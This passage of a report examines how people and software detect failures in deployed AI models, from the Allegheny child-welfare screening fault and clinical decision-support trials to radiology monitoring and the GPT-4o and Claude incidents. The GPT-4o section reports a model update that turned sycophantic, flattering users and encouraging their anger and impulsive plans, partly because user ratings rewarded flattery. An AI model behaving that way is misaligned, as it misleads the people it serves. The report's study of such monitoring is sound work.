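The mistaken flags look worse in the reanalysis than in the original study. Compared with reports that had correct scores and no flag, those with a mistaken flag had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated and seemed less likely to lead to services. The difference in investigations has a p-value of 0.02, above the researchers' threshold of 0.01, and they treat it as a hint of automation bias. The two studies are consistent, since staff may have overridden mistaken flags somewhat more often than correct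 ones and still have investigated families they would have left alone without a flag.

One reason may be that a high score discouraged further checking. In a survey early in the tool's use, more than 60% of call workers said they rarely or never searched the records again when the score was high. Most explained that the score already drew on those records, or that they had looked before.

*Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) studied Maryland cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. As Fogliato and colleagues summarise it, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was too low. The Allegheny staff, by contrast, seem to have coped better with scores that were too low. One agency's success in correcting a particular kind of error is therefore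 weak evidence that another agency will correct it.

### Whether experience helped

Many of the call workers had made these decisions for years without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, using 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018. They compared 11 senior workers, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior workers who started later and 49 temporary ones.

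For reports with the same displayed score and similar details, call workers were 12 percentage points more likely to order an investigation when the score was too low than when it was correct, and about 4 points less likely when it was too high. The workers' experience made no detectable difference. Among reports without a flag, the increase for scores that were too low was 14 points for senior and temporary workers and 15 for junior workers.

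Junior workers followed the score slightly more closely than senior workers. Each extra point raised the chance of investigation by 1.1 percentage points for junior workers and 0.8 for senior workers. Senior workers investigated more reports at every score. The study didn't measure which decisions were correct, so it can't establish whether either group's approach was better for children.

After the county repaired the fault, decisions matched the displayed scores much more closely. For reports about black or white children, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the chance of investigation of 0.6 percentage points before the repair and 1.9 percentage points after it. This could have happened even if call workers hadn't sensed a problem, because anyone's sound judgement will match a score less well when the score has random-looking errors. The county had also introduced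 a new version of the tool a few months before the repair, which may account for some of the change.

Because of the fault, a manager who saw only the displayed scores could also have falsely accused the call workers of racial bias and sent them for training. At the same displayed score, the workers investigated reports about black children 3.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children. But the displayed scores for white children were more likely to be too high. When Cheng and Chouldechova allowed for the direction of the error, the gap shrank to 0.2 points.

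### Who found the fault

Cheng and Chouldechova report that the call workers were unaware of the problem, and that it lasted until 1 February 2019, two and a half years after the tool's launch. Fogliato and colleagues credit the county with discovering it and praise the county's openness, but don't say who found it or when.

The county's 2019 account doesn't name the fault, but it describes a problem that would explain it. The tool looked for some inputs in the tables that hold finished records, while the details of a new report were still in temporary tables. A search of the wrong table could easily find nothing and produce a zero. The account also says that unusual changes in the data had required "manual detection by analysts monitoring the tool's performance". Analysts most likely found the fault by examining inputs across many reports, which no call worker was in a position to do.

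In the early survey, nearly three-quarters of call workers said that they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said that they often did. Some told a supervisor or contacted technical staff. The county later added a way to report surprising scores through the tool itself, and managers reviewed quality reports every month, but the fault persisted despite all of this.

A surprising score is weak evidence of a fault, because every risk model sometimes produces one. A call worker who sees an 8 for a family they expected to score about 14 can't tell whether a query has failed or the model lacks information the worker has, such as the arrival of a new boyfriend. The tool showed the score but not its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have helped staff spot the fault, but might also have led them to trust the displayed figures and stop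 checking the original records.

Even the analysts had a hard job. The first version calculated about 1,000 inputs, many of them near-duplicates with separate code, and didn't store enough of the intermediate steps. When the analysts found an error in one input, they had to check all the others for it and fix each instance separately.

The same tool's input data changed in ways that call workers could hardly have detected. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes a change in how the county's data sources classified mental health diagnoses. The new categories didn't match the ones in the training data, and there was no information available to link the two. The developers dropped most of these inputs from the second version, along with all the data on public benefits, which had also changed.

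Overriding a score protects one family but doesn't correct the next family's score. Thousands of faulty scores were spread among dozens of people, so each override looked like an ordinary difference of opinion. Such disagreements can reveal a fault only if someone collects them or has experts re-examine a sample of cases.

Case review can also fail without any fault in the model. In late 2017, staff shortages and a rise in calls led Allegheny's call workers to sort reports into piles by how serious they sounded, before completing the usual checks or running the score. A week or two later, some reports in the "not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. Frontline managers didn't report the problem, and the county admits it was lucky to notice. It now monitors how long each report waits for a decision and a score.

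### Experiments with unfamiliar cases

The fault in Allegheny's system gave the model false information about families like those in its training data. A covariate shift instead brings in more people who are unlike those in the training data, and a reviewer may not know which people they are.

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on how people use a model's advice under covariate shift. Participants relied on the model more for data unlike its training data than for familiar data, whereas a safeguard requires them to rely on it less. This may be because people also find unfamiliar cases difficult, and so look for help when the model is least able to give it.

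DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, in *Warnings and Endorsements*, studied a related problem in which people adjust a model's numerical predictions. Ideally, people would adjust predictions more for unusual cases than for ordinary ones. Suppose a model's predictions are 2 points too low for ordinary cases and 20 points too low for unusual ones. A person who can't tell the cases apart might add 8 points to everything, which leaves the ordinary predictions 6 points too high and the unusual ones 12 points too low.

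The online participants behaved much like this. Those who saw a mixture of cases, with no warning about which were unusual, gave answers 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one kind. Labelling the unusual cases reduced the error.

Some members of the comparison group saw only unusual cases and still did better than people who saw a mixture. If this carries over to hospitals, reviewers may adapt fairly well to a change that affects every patient, such as a new scanner, but badly to one that affects a few patients on each ward. The second kind of change is also harder to detect with a control chart.

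### From volunteers to professionals

Online participants usually have no training in the task, little to lose from a mistake and no information beyond what is on the screen. Call workers talk to a live caller, can check the records and have to consider a child's safety. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that even real call workers would treat an invented call like a real one.

These differences don't all favour professionals. Earlier research found that people defer less when they are accountable for the result, but more when the task is complex or time is short. A busy ward has all three conditions. The type of task may matter too. Most evidence of automation bias comes from tasks such as flying aircraft or reading scans, where a right answer exists at the time. Studies of forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, more often find that people trust the model too little. Allegheny's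 scores are forecasts, so the staff's willingness to override them may be weak evidence of how radiologists would behave.

In a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI, rose by about 3 percentage points with advice from a standard model, and fell by about 11 points with advice from a deliberately biased one. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce this drop.

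These clinicians had symptoms, test results and the X-ray itself to work from, so professional training and independent information were not enough to protect them. The Allegheny staff appear to have done better. Experience doesn't easily explain this, since junior and temporary workers corrected the scores about as well as senior ones. The errors in Allegheny were often small, while the biased model in the experiment gave plainly wrong diagnoses. Jabbour and colleagues could also compare decisions made with and without bad advice. The Allegheny researchers couldn't, so they could have missed some deference, especially in cases where a family needed an investigation and didn't get one.

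For a hospital, the lay experiments are best treated as evidence of what can go wrong. Their percentages depend on the task and probably won't carry over, but given the clinicians' results, it isn't safe to assume that professionals are immune.

### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

A reviewer can correct a model's errors only in cases that the reviewer gets right. Suppose a person and a model each classify the same 100 images and get 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 4 images, and the person could in principle correct about 16 of the model's 20 errors. If they are both wrong on 12, the person could correct at most 8.

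Error consistency measures this overlap, after allowing for the agreement one would expect by chance:

EC = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. In the example, chance alone would make both right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If both are actually right on 72 images and wrong on 12, the observed agreement is 0.84 and EC is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. An EC of 0 means the errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and an EC of 1 means the two fail on exactly the same images.

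In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used this measure on photographs of everyday objects that earlier researchers had blurred, faded or otherwise distorted. People and models assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The study covered 65 combinations of distortion and severity, with four people for each, and grouped the combinations by how much harder they made the task for people. In 58 of the 65, people's accuracy differed significantly from their accuracy on undistorted images.

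People's errors overlapped more with other people's than with those of almost any model. This is encouraging for case review because it suggests that a person is a more independent check on a model than on another person. When the images were badly blurred, people often did better than the models, and the errors of convolutional networks, an older type of image model, overlapped with people's hardly more than by chance. A reviewer would be most useful in such cases. With the most extreme distortions, though, people were only guessing, so they could not have corrected anything.

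Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers, human or model, chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. With moderate distortion, several models agreed with people on the wrong answer nearly as often as people agreed with each other, so some images seem to lead people and models to the same mistake. Models trained on both images and text made the most humanlike errors overall. If that holds for medical images, a hospital that replaces an older image model with one of these may gain accuracy but lose some of the protection that human review provided.

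Shared errors may also make people trust a model more. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021), Lu and Yin ran three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model when they have little information about its performance. Their reliance depended partly on how often the model agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. If a doctor and a model confidently made the same mistake, their agreement would seem to confirm that both were right.

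Xu and colleagues' results set a rough limit on what a reviewer could correct, under easier conditions than those on a ward. The participants looked at familiar objects and never saw a model's answer, so they could not defer to it. A radiologist who sees the model's answer first may abandon a correct reading, as many clinicians in the respiratory failure study probably did.

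## Auditing samples of cases and collecting user reports

In an audit, experts judge a sample of past cases, and the organiser can hide the model's answers to avoid swaying them. Their judgments come too late to help the patients in the sample, but they supply labels that a hospital often lacks. At the hypothetical hospital, the record might not have a field for "deteriorated", so somebody would have to read the notes to decide whether a patient had deteriorated.

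### Which records to read

The table shows how many of the model's errors the auditors should expect to find if they review 100 records, depending on where the records come from. The last row assumes that nurses urgently call a doctor to about 100 unflagged patients a week, and that these patients include nine in ten of those the model missed.

| Source of the 100 records | Normal week | After the laboratory feed breaks |
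|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 6 wrong flags, 1 missed patient | 7 wrong flags, 2 missed patients |
| The 100 flagged patients | 60 wrong flags | 70 wrong flags |
| The 900 unflagged patients | 1.1 missed patients | 2.2 missed patients |
| Unflagged patients with an urgent call | 9 missed patients | 18 missed patients |

A random sample of all patients gives a fair estimate of both precision and sensitivity. But about 89 of the 100 records will belong to patients who stayed well and whom the model correctly did not flag, so reviewers will learn very little from most of the records they read.

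Reading only flagged records is an efficient way to measure precision, and here it would also pick up the fault fairly soon. About 140 flagged records, or a week and a half of flags, give an 80% chance of detecting the fall in precision from 40% to 30%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That works only because the broken feed happened to replace right flags with wrong ones. Suppose a different fault cut the flags from 100 to 75, of which 30 were right. Precision would still be 40%, and the auditors would find nothing amiss while the model missed the same ten extra patients. (A simple count of flags would catch that fault.)

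A targeted sample concentrates on records where errors are likely, such as those with an urgent call. It finds far more missed patients than the other samples, but it leaves out anyone who deteriorated without a nurse calling a doctor. To cover them, the auditors could also read 80 of the other 800 unflagged records, chosen at random, and count each one ten times. The estimate for the whole hospital would then be unbiased but imprecise, because a single missed patient among those 80 would add ten to the total.

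### How many records it takes

An audit of 100 random unflagged records should find about one missed patient in a normal week and about two after the feed breaks. Random variation can easily hide this difference, because the auditors would find two or more missed patients in 31% of normal weeks and one or none in 33% of weeks with the broken feed.

In a sample of n records, auditors would expect to find n/90 missed patients normally and n/45 after the fault. The standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected count, so the two ranges overlap heavily until n reaches the hundreds. With 800 records, the auditors would expect about 9 missed patients normally and 18 with the fault. If they raised an alarm at 15 or more, they would have about a 4% chance of a false alarm and just under an 80% chance of detecting the fault. At 100 records a week, the audit would take eight weeks, during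 which the model would miss 80 extra patients.

That calculation treats the normal rate of missed patients as known. A hospital that had to estimate that rate from an earlier audit would need about 1,600 records from each period. The targeted sample reaches the same counts of 9 and 18 with 100 records, so good targeting here reduces the reading by seven-eighths.

Radiologists often review the scans on which the AI and the original report disagree. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* evaluates a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on CT scans. The tool and the reports disagreed on 95 of 3,316 patients, so experts had to re-read fewer than 3% of the scans. Of the 717 patients found to have a clot, the original radiologists had missed 60 and the tool 23, which gives the tool a sensitivity of 96.8%. But the experts would not have seen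 any clots that both had missed. If there were 20 of those, the tool's sensitivity would be about 94%.

Results from this kind of audit also depend on whether the radiologists had seen the AI's answer. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, describes a study of 32,501 scans at the American health system Northwell Health, where the AI and the radiologists agreed 97.8% of the time. The trade magazine Respiratory Therapy reports that the experts sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of the roughly 700 disagreements, whereas in the smaller study the tool was usually right. The Northwell radiologists worked with the AI's results, so they had presumably accepted many of its correct flags before anyone counted the disagreements.

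### When the experts disagree

Two experts reading the same record don't always agree. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026), two radiologists judged the same items about chest X-rays. Their kappa was 0.57 on one set of 328 items and higher on the other sets.

Small differences in judgement matter a lot when errors are rare. Suppose the invented hospital's auditors wrongly decide that 1% of the patients who stayed well had deteriorated. In 800 unflagged records, that adds about 8 false cases to the 9 real ones. The total of 17 would set off the alarm most of the time, even though nothing had happened to the model. A new auditor with a slightly looser definition of "deteriorated" could therefore produce nearly the same result as the broken feed.

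A common precaution is to have two experts read each record and a third settle any disagreement. The hospital can also check whether the readers' standards have changed by slipping some old records into each audit, without telling the readers, and comparing their new verdicts with their earlier ones.

Reviewing 800 records at ten minutes each takes 133 hours of expert time, or 267 if two people read each record. *Large language models for automatable real-world performance monitoring*, which compares language models with a panel of doctors, calls clinicians' review costly, slow and difficult to sustain.

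### Agreement buttons and language models

An easier way to collect labels is a button that lets radiologists record in one click whether they agree with the AI. Balci, in *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, reports a March 2026 talk by Geraldine Dean, the AI lead at Epsom and St Helier, an English hospital trust. Her team had a set of cases in which the radiologists and the AI were known to agree, but the button clicks showed only 70% agreement. If that is typical, a hospital relying on the button would record a disagreement in three of every ten cases where the radiologist and the AI agreed. Balci's account appears on the site of a company that sells monitoring software, doesn't give the number of cases and cites no paper, so the 70% is best read as a general warning about such buttons.

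Real agreement can also change while the model stays the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have come to trust the tool more without the tool having improved. The agreement rate can't show whether that added trust was justified.

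Language models offer a way to get labels from reports that radiologists write anyway. A typical audit works like this:

1. The AI tool marks a scan as positive or negative.
2. The radiologist writes the usual report.
3. A language model reads the report and records whether it describes the condition.
4. Software compares that answer with the tool's.
5. Radiologists re-read the scans on which the two differ.

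In *Beyond FDA Clearance*, Dapamede, Li and colleagues (2024) used a small language model, run on the hospital's own computers, to check two commercial tools against reports on 8,966 lung scans and 14,637 head scans. *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring* applied the full procedure to 11,999 lung scans and defined drift as a lasting rise in the disagreement rate above its expected range. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) had several language models vote on whether each report described bleeding in the brain, and two radiologists checked a sample of the reports.

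The language-model method can be much faster than human review. In Dean's talk, it took 3 days to review 100,000 cases from a neurology tool that gives over 100 findings per case, while people doing the same job were still working on day 64. These figures are as weakly sourced as the 70%, and they don't show how accurate the faster review was. But Balci mentions a separate test on 1,000 lung scans, in which the language model's results were closer than the button's to the verdict of four independent radiologists.

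Even an accurate language model can only extract what the radiologist wrote. In the study of 3,316 patients, the radiologists' reports omitted 60 clots that the tool had found. An audit that assumed the reports were correct would have counted those 60 as the tool's mistakes and estimated its precision at about 91%, whereas the re-reading put it above 99%. Step 5 corrects this kind of error, but it can't correct cases in which the AI misses a bleed and the radiologist, reassured by the negative result, misses it too.

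When a tool produces text, such as a summary of a patient's notes, the auditing model grades that text directly. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) recommend giving the auditing model explicit written criteria, checking its grades against those of experts, and preferably choosing it from a different family than the tool's model. A model from the same family may share the blind spots of the one it is grading.

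### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody was testing for, because users, unlike auditors, don't have to decide in advance what counts as an error. The best-documented examples come from companies that run language models for millions of people.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations before the launch had generally looked good, as had A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had only this impression to go on because none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI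 went ahead with the release.

OpenAI watched usage and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. Three days is quick, and the size of the audience must have helped, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million users a week.

User feedback was also part of the cause. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like flattering answers, so ratings can rise as the model gets worse. Users noticed this update because the change was large, but a milder one might have continued to get good ratings.

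OpenAI now says it will block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good. That rule would have stopped the launch in this case. But the company doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so outsiders can't judge how many good launches the rule would delay.

### Three bugs in Claude, August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults, which were hard to detect, in the systems that run its Claude models. From 5 August 2025, software sent some requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company balanced traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

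The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from the compiler that prepares the model's code for Google's chips. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and this fault sometimes removed the most likely one. Whether it occurred depended on unrelated operations, so the same question could get a good answer one minute and a bad one the next.

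Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual ones. It started investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The Decoder reports that by then developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some suspected the company of deliberately throttling its models. Anthropic denies this but agrees that something was wrong.

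Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, which the company attributes partly to noisy scores and to Claude often recovering from a single mistake. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system, but even these would have had difficulty detecting the problem in early August, when about 8 of every 1,000 test questions would have reached the wrong servers. If the model had got all 8 wrong, its score would have fallen by less than one percentage point, which is about as much as a score on 1,000 questions varies by chance.

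Some users could see the problem much more clearly, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up messages tended to go there too, and they could get a series of poor answers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic also depended on users for examples because its privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, especially unreported ones. In *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. Better engineering might have made some of those reports unnecessary. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks on single pieces of code.

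### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar case followed seven months later, when on 14 April *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints about Claude's performance. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who no longer trusted Claude with complex engineering.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the company's products. In early March the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before answering, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which it accepted, so the failure was less in detection than in judging how much users would mind.

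The second change contained a bug. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the software kept deleting it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Staff who used the product mostly didn't notice it, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid it. When the company later gave the faulty code and the related code needed for context to a newer model, Opus 4.7, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

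The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set run during the investigation showed a 3% drop.

| Problem | Began | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
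| Claude: foreign characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: compiler fault (Haiku 3.5 model) | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: short answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The short delays make detection look slightly better than it was, because three of the faults (the foreign characters, the compiler fault and the short answers) began when an investigation was about to start or already under way. The delay was a month for the misrouting, which began with a small share of requests and had no obvious symptom. Anthropic says it again had trouble telling early reports from normal variation in 2026, and that neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems at first. It credits the users who sent feedback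 or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

These are the companies' own accounts, and they cover incidents that became public. Degradation that no user noticed would not have led to a postmortem, so the cases can't show what share of failures user reports catch.

### What user reports leave out

User reports over-represent failures that are easy to see, as the missing thyroid reminders in Boston showed. Suppose staff at the invented hospital report one in ten wrong flags but only one in a hundred missed patients. In a normal week, with 60 wrong flags and 10 missed patients, they would file 6 reports of wrong flags, and they would report a missed patient once every ten weeks. After the laboratory feed breaks, they would file 7 reports of wrong flags a week and report a missed patient once every five weeks. Hardly anyone would notice the difference. Worse, nearly all the reports would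 concern needless flags, and a manager who responded by making the model flag fewer patients would cause it to miss even more.

Chatbot users are better able to catch a model's errors than these staff. A programmer can often see within minutes that the chatbot's code doesn't run, and millions of others are using the same model. The companies' experience is therefore weak evidence that hospitals can rely on user reports. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, think user complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor generative AI in health.

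Counting reports doesn't give a failure rate. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain why, using the crash reports that American regulators collect on automated driving. Several reports may describe one crash, some companies have better access to crash information than others, and the reports don't include how far the cars drove. If one company reports 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports 5 in 1 million, the second has fewer crashes but more than twice the rate. Official databases of harm from medical devices have similar problems.

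User reports can also increase because of publicity. After newspapers write about a decline in a model's performance, users may blame the model for mistakes they would have ignored a month earlier. To find out whether errors have become more common, the company or hospital has to score a sample of cases from before and after the reported decline.

Individual user reports are most useful when they include an example of the problem and the time it happened. When complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a change it had made to its servers that day.

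## Combining automated monitoring with human review

A team can match users' complaints with a log of server changes, combining what people notice with what software records. Software can also flag predictions that look doubtful for a reviewer, or select which cases a person sees. People can label a small sample of cases, which the software uses to correct its estimate of the model's performance.

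### What a warning can add

If the invented hospital's broken laboratory feed leaves 400 of the week's 1,000 patients without results, the software could put "laboratory results missing" next to their scores. Nurses normally check only the 100 patients the model flags, so this warning would alert them to some patients whom case review never reaches. But they would have to assess hundreds of people to find the ten extra patients the model misses.

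Whether warnings help also depends on what reviewers do when there is no warning. Suppose a hospital's model makes 100 errors, and reviewers working alone correct 30 of them. The hospital then adds a monitor that flags 60 of the errors, and reviewers correct half of those. The table shows how the total number of corrected errors depends on how many of the 40 unflagged errors they correct.

| Share of the other 40 errors that reviewers correct | Corrected with a warning | Corrected without a warning | Total |
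|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as before | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| 15% | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If reviewers assume that every unflagged prediction is right, the whole gain from the monitor disappears. After a shift, they could correct fewer errors than they did before they had the monitor. If the monitor then flagged only 40 of the 100 errors and reviewers checked only flagged predictions, they would correct 20.

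The first row may be optimistic even if reviewers stay alert. Errors that the monitor misses are likely to be hard for people to catch too, so reviewers may always have corrected fewer than 30% of them.

### Warnings about unusual inputs

*Warnings and Endorsements* also tested a simple warning, which told participants when a case's inputs were outliers compared with the training data, and an "endorsement", which told them when the inputs were typical. On average, warnings brought participants' answers 35% closer to the best possible prediction, endorsements 28% closer, and the two together 49% closer.

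Without messages, judging a mixture of cases increased participants' distance from the best prediction by 143% to 176%. Both messages together would remove most of this increase, leaving participants about 24% to 41% further away than people who saw only one kind of case.

In a third experiment, the messages also worked for cases only slightly outside the training range, which matters because a real shift seldom produces only extreme values. But the method works only when the inputs look unusual. A weight entered in the wrong units may still be within the training range, and the software can't detect a new treatment that the model's inputs don't record. In both cases, the software might even label a wrong prediction as reliable.

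### A second opinion from five other models

Another kind of warning comes from comparing the model's answer with those of other models trained for the same task. A hospital can use this method even if the model's vendor won't reveal how the model works. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor, the Ensembled Monitoring Model, built at Stanford University for tools that look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans.

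1. Five submodels with different designs learn to detect bleeds from 18,370 scans in a public dataset.
2. For each new scan, the commercial tool and the five submodels each answer yes or no.
3. The monitor counts how many submodels agree with the tool.
4. If all five agree, the radiologist can have more confidence than usual in the tool's answer. If the tool reports a bleed and no more than two submodels agree, the radiologist should have less. If the tool reports no bleed, the monitor advises less confidence only when all five submodels disagree.

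The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 scans, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. The FDA-cleared tool it was monitoring was right on 2,327 scans. The monitor's five submodels all agreed with the tool on 1,479 of those, and at least one disagreed on the other 848. The tool was wrong on the remaining 592 scans, and all five submodels made the same mistake on 138 of them.

Fang and colleagues describe those 138 scans as a small share, about 4% of the total. But they account for 23% of the tool's errors, and on every one the monitor's output would have been a signal to the radiologist to be more confident. Most involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like blood, such as calcium deposits, which can also mislead a radiologist.

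The published counts imply that the tool missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds. The next table shows the warnings' estimated effect in 1,000 scans when the tool reports no bleed, based on the study's results. A false alarm here is a warning about a correct answer.

| Scans with a bleed | Bleeds the tool misses | Missed bleeds with a warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 121 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 61 | 11 | 13 |
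| 5% | 20 | 4 | 14 |

The warnings catch less than a fifth of the missed bleeds in every row, and as bleeds become rarer, false alarms outnumber correct warnings. At Stanford, bleeds appeared on about 35% of inpatient scans, 9% of outpatient scans and 7% of emergency scans, so the best setting for one department would work poorly in another. A looser rule would catch more missed bleeds but produce many more false alarms, since at least one submodel disagreed on 45% of the scans that the tool had correctly called negative.

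Warnings about positive answers catch more mistakes per false alarm when bleeds are rare. At a prevalence of 5%, they would identify about 11 of the tool's mistakes per 1,000 scans, with one or two false alarms. The researchers conclude that the benefits outweigh the false alarms at every prevalence they tested, but they compare a relative gain in accuracy with what appears to be a share of all scans. If both are counted in scans, the numbers of mistakes identified and false alarms are about equal at a prevalence of 30%.

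All the published gains in accuracy rest on the assumption that a radiologist who gets a warning always reaches the right answer. No radiologists read scans with the monitor's advice in this study, so it can't show how many errors they would correct or whether they would look less carefully when all five submodels agreed with the tool.

The study also didn't follow the tool through a data shift. The researchers suggest tracking agreement over weeks or months, since a sustained change might mean the patients or scanners had changed. But if a new scanner caused the same errors in the tool and the submodels, agreement could stay high. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, also report that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race. A hospital whose patients change may therefore have to recheck the monitor as well as the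 tool.

### Hiding doubtful predictions

Software can also hide a doubtful prediction instead of warning about it, which is called selective prediction. The usual argument is that clinicians will then decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, using written cases of acute respiratory failure like those in the group's 2023 study. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was contributing to the patient's respiratory failure.

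Each clinician judged three patients without AI and six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and the other 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. The results below cover only those doubtful predictions, about 90% of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that were correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
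| Conditions diagnosed in patients who did not have them | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Conditions missed in patients who had them | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the predictions undid nearly all the harm to overall accuracy, but it also seems to have changed the kind of mistakes clinicians made. Of every 100 conditions that patients had, clinicians missed 39 without AI and 46 when told that the model was deferring to them. That difference could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments, about 35% in relative terms, was statistically significant. For a dangerous condition that is easy to treat, this change could do more harm than good even though overall accuracy is almost the same.

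Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions. If so, the effect of hiding one doubtful prediction on decisions depends on whether the others remain visible.

Wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 21 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 6 points among physicians. The study was too small to test this difference reliably. Clinicians also always reviewed the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with those cases.

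The biggest limitation for a hospital is that the researchers knew the right answers when they chose which predictions to hide. They deliberately hid a few correct ones to make the selection imperfect, but a real system would have to rely on something like the model's confidence. If a shift causes the model to make wrong predictions with high confidence, the system will keep displaying them. The study shows what happens when software picks out ordinary errors, but not whether any software could do so after a shift.

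### Routing cases by confidence

Routing goes further than a warning, because the software decides some cases alone and sends the rest to people. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes a 2025 study of this approach by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands. They used 41,469 past mammography exams from the Dutch screening programme, in which two radiologists normally read every exam.

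For each exam, their model estimated the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty was low, the model's result alone determined whether the woman was sent home or recalled for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The researchers set the thresholds using exams from half of the women and tested them on exams from the other half.

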